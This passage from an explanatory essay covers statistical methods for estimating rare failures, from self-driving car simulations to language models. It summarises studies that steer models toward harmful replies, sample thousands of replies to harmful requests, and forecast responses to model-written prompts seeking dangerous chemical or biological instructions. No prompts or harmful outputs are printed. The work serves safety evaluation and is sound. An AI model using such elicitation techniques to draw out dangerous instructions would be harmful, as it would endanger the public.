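The first term ensures that any manoeuvre real drivers make can occur in a test, even if its crash probability is wrongly estimated as zero. It also limits each manoeuvre's weight, $P(u)/q(u)$, which can never exceed 2 when $\varepsilon=0.5$, for example. The simulation weighted each test by the product of the weights of its altered manoeuvres. Feng, Yan and colleagues altered fewer than 2 percent of the manoeuvres made near the tested car.

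In the altered traffic, one simulated self-driving car crashed in about 1 in 22 tests, each 400 metres long, whereas it would have crashed in about 1 in 6 million in unaltered traffic. After weighting, the rates of all five types of crash agreed with those from unaltered traffic, within the precision of the tests. Estimating the crash rate with a margin of error of 30 percent took about 23,000 tests instead of 141 million. For another simulated car, the method was about 500 times faster than ordinary testing.

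*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed mixture with a neural network that learned how likely a dangerous manoeuvre should be at each moment. The network was rewarded for making the estimated crash rate more precise, not simply for causing crashes. On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car's unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times its rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates again agreed. The method needed 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

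One failed variant is a warning that other adversarial searches could also find more failures as they train and still give the wrong rate. In this variant, the network learned from traffic that its own latest choices had produced. It caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the finished version underestimated the crash rate. A likely reason is that it kept returning to the kinds of crash it had already found and seldom produced the others.

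The researchers also tested a real Lincoln on two tracks, where its software reacted to virtual cars as if they were on the road. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary testing would need more than 20 million tests on each track. Nobody could drive that many to check the estimates, so the evidence that the weighting works comes from the simulations.

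In both studies, an estimate counts as accurate if it agrees with simulated ordinary traffic. If real drivers brake harder than the simulated ones, weighting will reproduce the simulation's mistake. This reliance on simulation weakens the earlier study's conclusion that one simulated car was about as safe as human drivers on US highways. The study gave figures of 513,000 miles per accident for the car and 479,000 for human drivers, but the car's figure comes from a model of dry roads in daylight, while the human figure presumably includes rain and darkness.

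The simulations also left out many kinds of failure, because they varied the behaviour of other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather or the difficulty of recognising objects. No number of these tests would have revealed Waymo's trouble with floodwater, school buses or a remote worker's wrong answer.

### Exact weights for a model's replies

Unlike with traffic, a tester can work out exact weights for a language model's replies, given access to the probability the model calculates for each word it writes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common. They sampled replies from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those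 from repeatedly sampling the original model, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

Counting rare replies can change how safe a model looks. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests. When they took only the most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent.

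*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that appears once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times daily. To estimate how often such a behaviour occurs, the paper's method samples from the original model but copies half-written replies that seem to be heading towards it, dividing each reply's weight among its copies. For example, if a half-written reply with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each gets 0.001. The estimate is right on average however the method chooses which replies to copy, but poor choices make it less precise.

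These methods estimate the failure rate for a single prompt, and rewording the prompt can change that rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw out a harmful reply. Paraphrasing one question raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. To estimate a rate for all use, a developer would need to know how often people choose each wording. The researchers leave estimates based on ordinary users' prompts to future work.

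### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can still provide information about rare failures if some inputs came close to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to predict how a model would behave when given many more prompts. They measured the probability that each prompt would produce a particular unwanted behaviour, then predicted the highest such probability in a larger set of prompts.

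The prediction rests on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let $p$ now stand for the probability that one prompt produces the behaviour, and define its score as

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

The score rises with $p$. If the theory's conditions hold, the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$ follows a simple rule at the high end:

$$\log(\text{share above }\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

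Jones and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the sample and extended the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase shrinks what remains by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 test prompts would therefore have reason to expect some later.

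To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts meant to obtain instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, with 100,000 prompts per substance. They used small samples to predict the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86 percent.

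The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than 2 percentage points. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

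The researchers also made a forecast that is closer to a failure rate. They predicted what share of prompts would be highly likely to produce a revealing keyword, in cases where such prompts were too rare to expect even one in the sample. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands. The invented postal company could say only that its error rate on ordinary photographs was probably below 0.006. Near misses might have allowed a much narrower estimate, but only if the pattern among them continued beyond the sample.

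It is uncertain whether the trend continues at the scale of real use. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 prompts to a day of ChatGPT's messages would require extrapolating more than two millionfold. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments. However, each line is fitted to only ten points, and a small error in its slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. The sample may also contain no prompt of the kind that matters most.

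The forecasts also apply only to more prompts of the same kind as those tested. A model wrote these prompts specifically to obtain dangerous instructions, so the results don't give a rate per message from ordinary users. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to multiply the forecast rate by the share of users' messages that resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues assumed that the sample and later use had the same mix of prompts and left changes in that mix to future work.

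### When the numbers can't be trusted

The most common obstacle is that nobody knows $p$. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from an existing dataset, assuming the data were a random sample of use, but acknowledged that this assumption may be false. An error in $p$ leads directly to an error in the result.

A search can also miss failures without any sign that it has. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways to estimate how often random inputs would make small language models produce a particular word or symbol. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest cases, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the word or symbol, and so returned an estimate of zero.

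Such a method can be right on average and still mislead almost everyone who uses it. If 99 runs return zero and one finds a failure with a very large weight, their average may be correct, but a developer who runs the test once will probably conclude that the failure never happens. Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depended on how they penalised errors. A method that tended to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, while their own less biased method often did better when they penalised both kinds of error about equally.

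Use can also change after release. Suppose a video teaches people to photograph their envelopes beside cats, and the share of such photographs rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Their contribution to the failure rate then rises from 0.00004 to 0.004. If the company has recorded the 40 percent error rate for photographs with cats separately, it can update the estimate without repeating the test, but it can't do this for a kind of photograph that nobody thought to test.

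### Does a noise pattern have a frequency?

The weights also show more exactly why computed noise and pasted pictures differ as evidence about failure rates. Hardly any exact image occurs twice, so $p(x)$ is close to zero even for a normal photograph. Testers therefore have to estimate how often a kind of scene occurs, then test typical examples of it. An envelope beside a cat is a kind of scene they can count in a sample of users' photographs.

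A pixel-level perturbation seldom belongs to a kind of input whose frequency could be used to estimate the failure rate. The nearest kind might be photographs with faint grain, which are common, but computed noise is not typical grain, since almost all random grain of the same strength leaves the label unchanged. Giving the computed pattern the frequency of grainy photographs would therefore greatly overstate the failure rate, while giving it its own frequency would make its contribution practically zero. A tester who wants to know how often grain causes errors has to sample ordinary grain.

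If an attacker adds the noise, its frequency depends on the attacker's choices. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) leaves attackers out of its method because their behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution. A company can use last month's photographs to estimate how many cats to expect next month, but it can learn little from them about an attack that nobody has tried yet.

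The same paper proposes that testers look for "operational" adversarial examples, meaning errors on inputs fairly likely to occur in use. All of these are natural, but many natural errors are too rare to qualify. For comparison, the paper cites a finding that about a third of the bugs in some traditional software would take 5,000 years of everyday use to appear. Testers who search only natural inputs can still spend most of their effort on such rare errors.

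Pasted pictures fall between computed noise and real scenes. If customers send only unedited photographs, they will never send the composite of a cat and an envelope, so it is useful only as a substitute for a real cat beside a real envelope. The weight corrects only for how often that real scene occurs. The company would still have to photograph some real cats beside envelopes to learn how much their effect differs from a pasted cat's.

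Some services receive composite images, such as pictures that people have added stickers to before sharing. A pasted cat is an ordinary input for these services, and the operator can count how often one appears.
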